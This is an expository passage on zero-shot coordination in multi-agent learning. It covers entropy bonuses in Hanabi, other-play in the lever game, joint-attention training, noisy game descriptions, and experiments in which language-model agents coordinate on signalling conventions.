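The size of the entropy bonus can matter much more than all these details. Many policy-gradient methods add this bonus to reward entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. The bonus is usually small, but Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, increased it in an otherwise standard algorithm. After training, their agents always took their most probable action. The table gives the agents' Hanabi scores with separately trained partners, followed in brackets by their scores with the partners they trained with.

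| Players | Cross-play with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 | Cross-play with a higher coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.45 (24.51) | 24.45 (24.48) |
| 3 | 3.57 (24.76) | 24.28 (24.48) |
| 4 | 0.31 (24.59) | 24.10 (24.34) |
| 5 | 0.32 (24.09) | 21.27 (23.32) |

The higher coefficient was 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. With two players, it almost eliminated the loss from playing with a separately trained agent, and the programmer did not have to supply any symmetries. Agents trained with different coefficients also played together almost perfectly, as long as both coefficients were high and close to each other.

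In an example from Forkel and colleagues, two players choose among three actions. If both choose from the first two, they earn 2 for matching and lose 2 otherwise. If either chooses the third, they earn 1. Against a partner that picks each action a third of the time, the first two actions each earn 1/3 on average, and the third earns 1. With a small bonus, a chance preference for the first action can grow until both players always choose it. A large bonus keeps both players undecided between the first two actions, so they come to prefer the third.

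Forkel and colleagues proved that in any cooperative game of this kind, a large enough bonus leads players to the same policies from any starting point, and that these policies respect all the game's symmetries. The theorem covers players who follow the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. They had also claimed a proof for noisy steps of ordinary size, but withdrew it after finding a mistake.

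The policies that players reach this way may be poor. In the lever game, against a partner that pulls all ten levers equally often, each of the nine is worth 0.1 on average and the tenth only 0.09. A large bonus therefore leads both players to favour the nine equally, and they match about one time in nine, as they did after self-play. Forkel and colleagues describe a similar failure with three levers worth 3, 3 and 2, where players score 1.5 on average instead of 2. In Yokai, the loss from playing with a stranger disappeared only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

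### When the game has no odd lever

Other-play succeeds in the lever game because one lever differs from the rest. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied a game in which two agents must pick the same card out of five. The cards' positions and colours are interchangeable, so no card stands out. Agents trained separately with other-play matched no more often than chance (20%), and a high entropy bonus did not help.

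Benintendi and colleagues then let each agent see which part of the scene its partner's network was attending to, and trained it to attend to the objects its partner would attend to next. Over seven steps the agents converged on one card, and agents from separate runs matched 82% of the time. The method still used other-play, because without it the agents went back to private codes. It also required a channel for signals during play, which the original problem does not provide.

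Designers also need the same description of the game. If one designer's description wrongly gives the payoff of 0.9 to a different lever, their agents will never choose the same lever, even if both designers run other-play correctly. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by training agents on many games while showing them only inexact versions of each. These agents coordinated well with new partners even without exact common knowledge of the game.

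### Language models and a shared principle

Agents built on language models often get no training for a particular task and work out what to do from a written description. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested such agents on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. The pair gains 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by turning a light on or leaving it off, which doesn't affect the payoff. She can instead remove the wall that blocks Bob's view of the animal, which reduces the payoff by 5 and so guarantees the pair 5. Signalling is better on average only if Alice and Bob read the light the same way more than 75% of the time.

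Five models each wrote programs for both roles. The programs averaged 9.75 when one program played both roles, 2.41 when the same model had written the two programs separately, and −0.51 when different models had written them. Some matched "cat" with the light on because "cat" comes first alphabetically. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, and so matched "cat" with the light off. An alphabetical rule would give different answers in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

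Using the same model is therefore not enough, and telling a model about it can make coordination worse. In a version where models chose each move directly, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of games. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in only about 5% of games. In the rest, it turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. Labels do help when the models interpret them the same way. In another game, separately written programs used alphabetical order to earn 9.53 out of 10, while the safe choice that needs no labels earns 8.

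Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models the same written principle, which told them to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. The programs' average score rose to 4.55 when the same model had written both programs and to 4.46 when different models had written them. But the principle can make agents too cautious. In a ten-round game where two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast could establish a code as they played, the principle led them to choose the safe option in every round, which reduced their average score from 95.8 to 50.

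### Partners who did not agree to the rule

The expected payoffs in the lever game show what happens when only one designer uses other-play.

| | Partner trained by self-play | Partner trained by other-play |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained by self-play | 0.11 | 0 |
| Agent trained by other-play | 0 | 0.9 |

Choosing a training method is a coordination game. If both designers use self-play, neither gains by switching alone. If an agent meets partners at random, other-play is the better choice once more than about 11% of those partners use it. Designers who share the aim of zero-shot coordination can still fail to coordinate if they use different methods, because an other-play agent would pull the tenth lever while a partner trained with a large entropy bonus would pull one of the other nine.

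In richer games, other-play can also help with partners who do not know of it. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with two programs. The players averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The test was small, but the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. People cannot know a program's private codes, so they do better with a program that has fewer of them.
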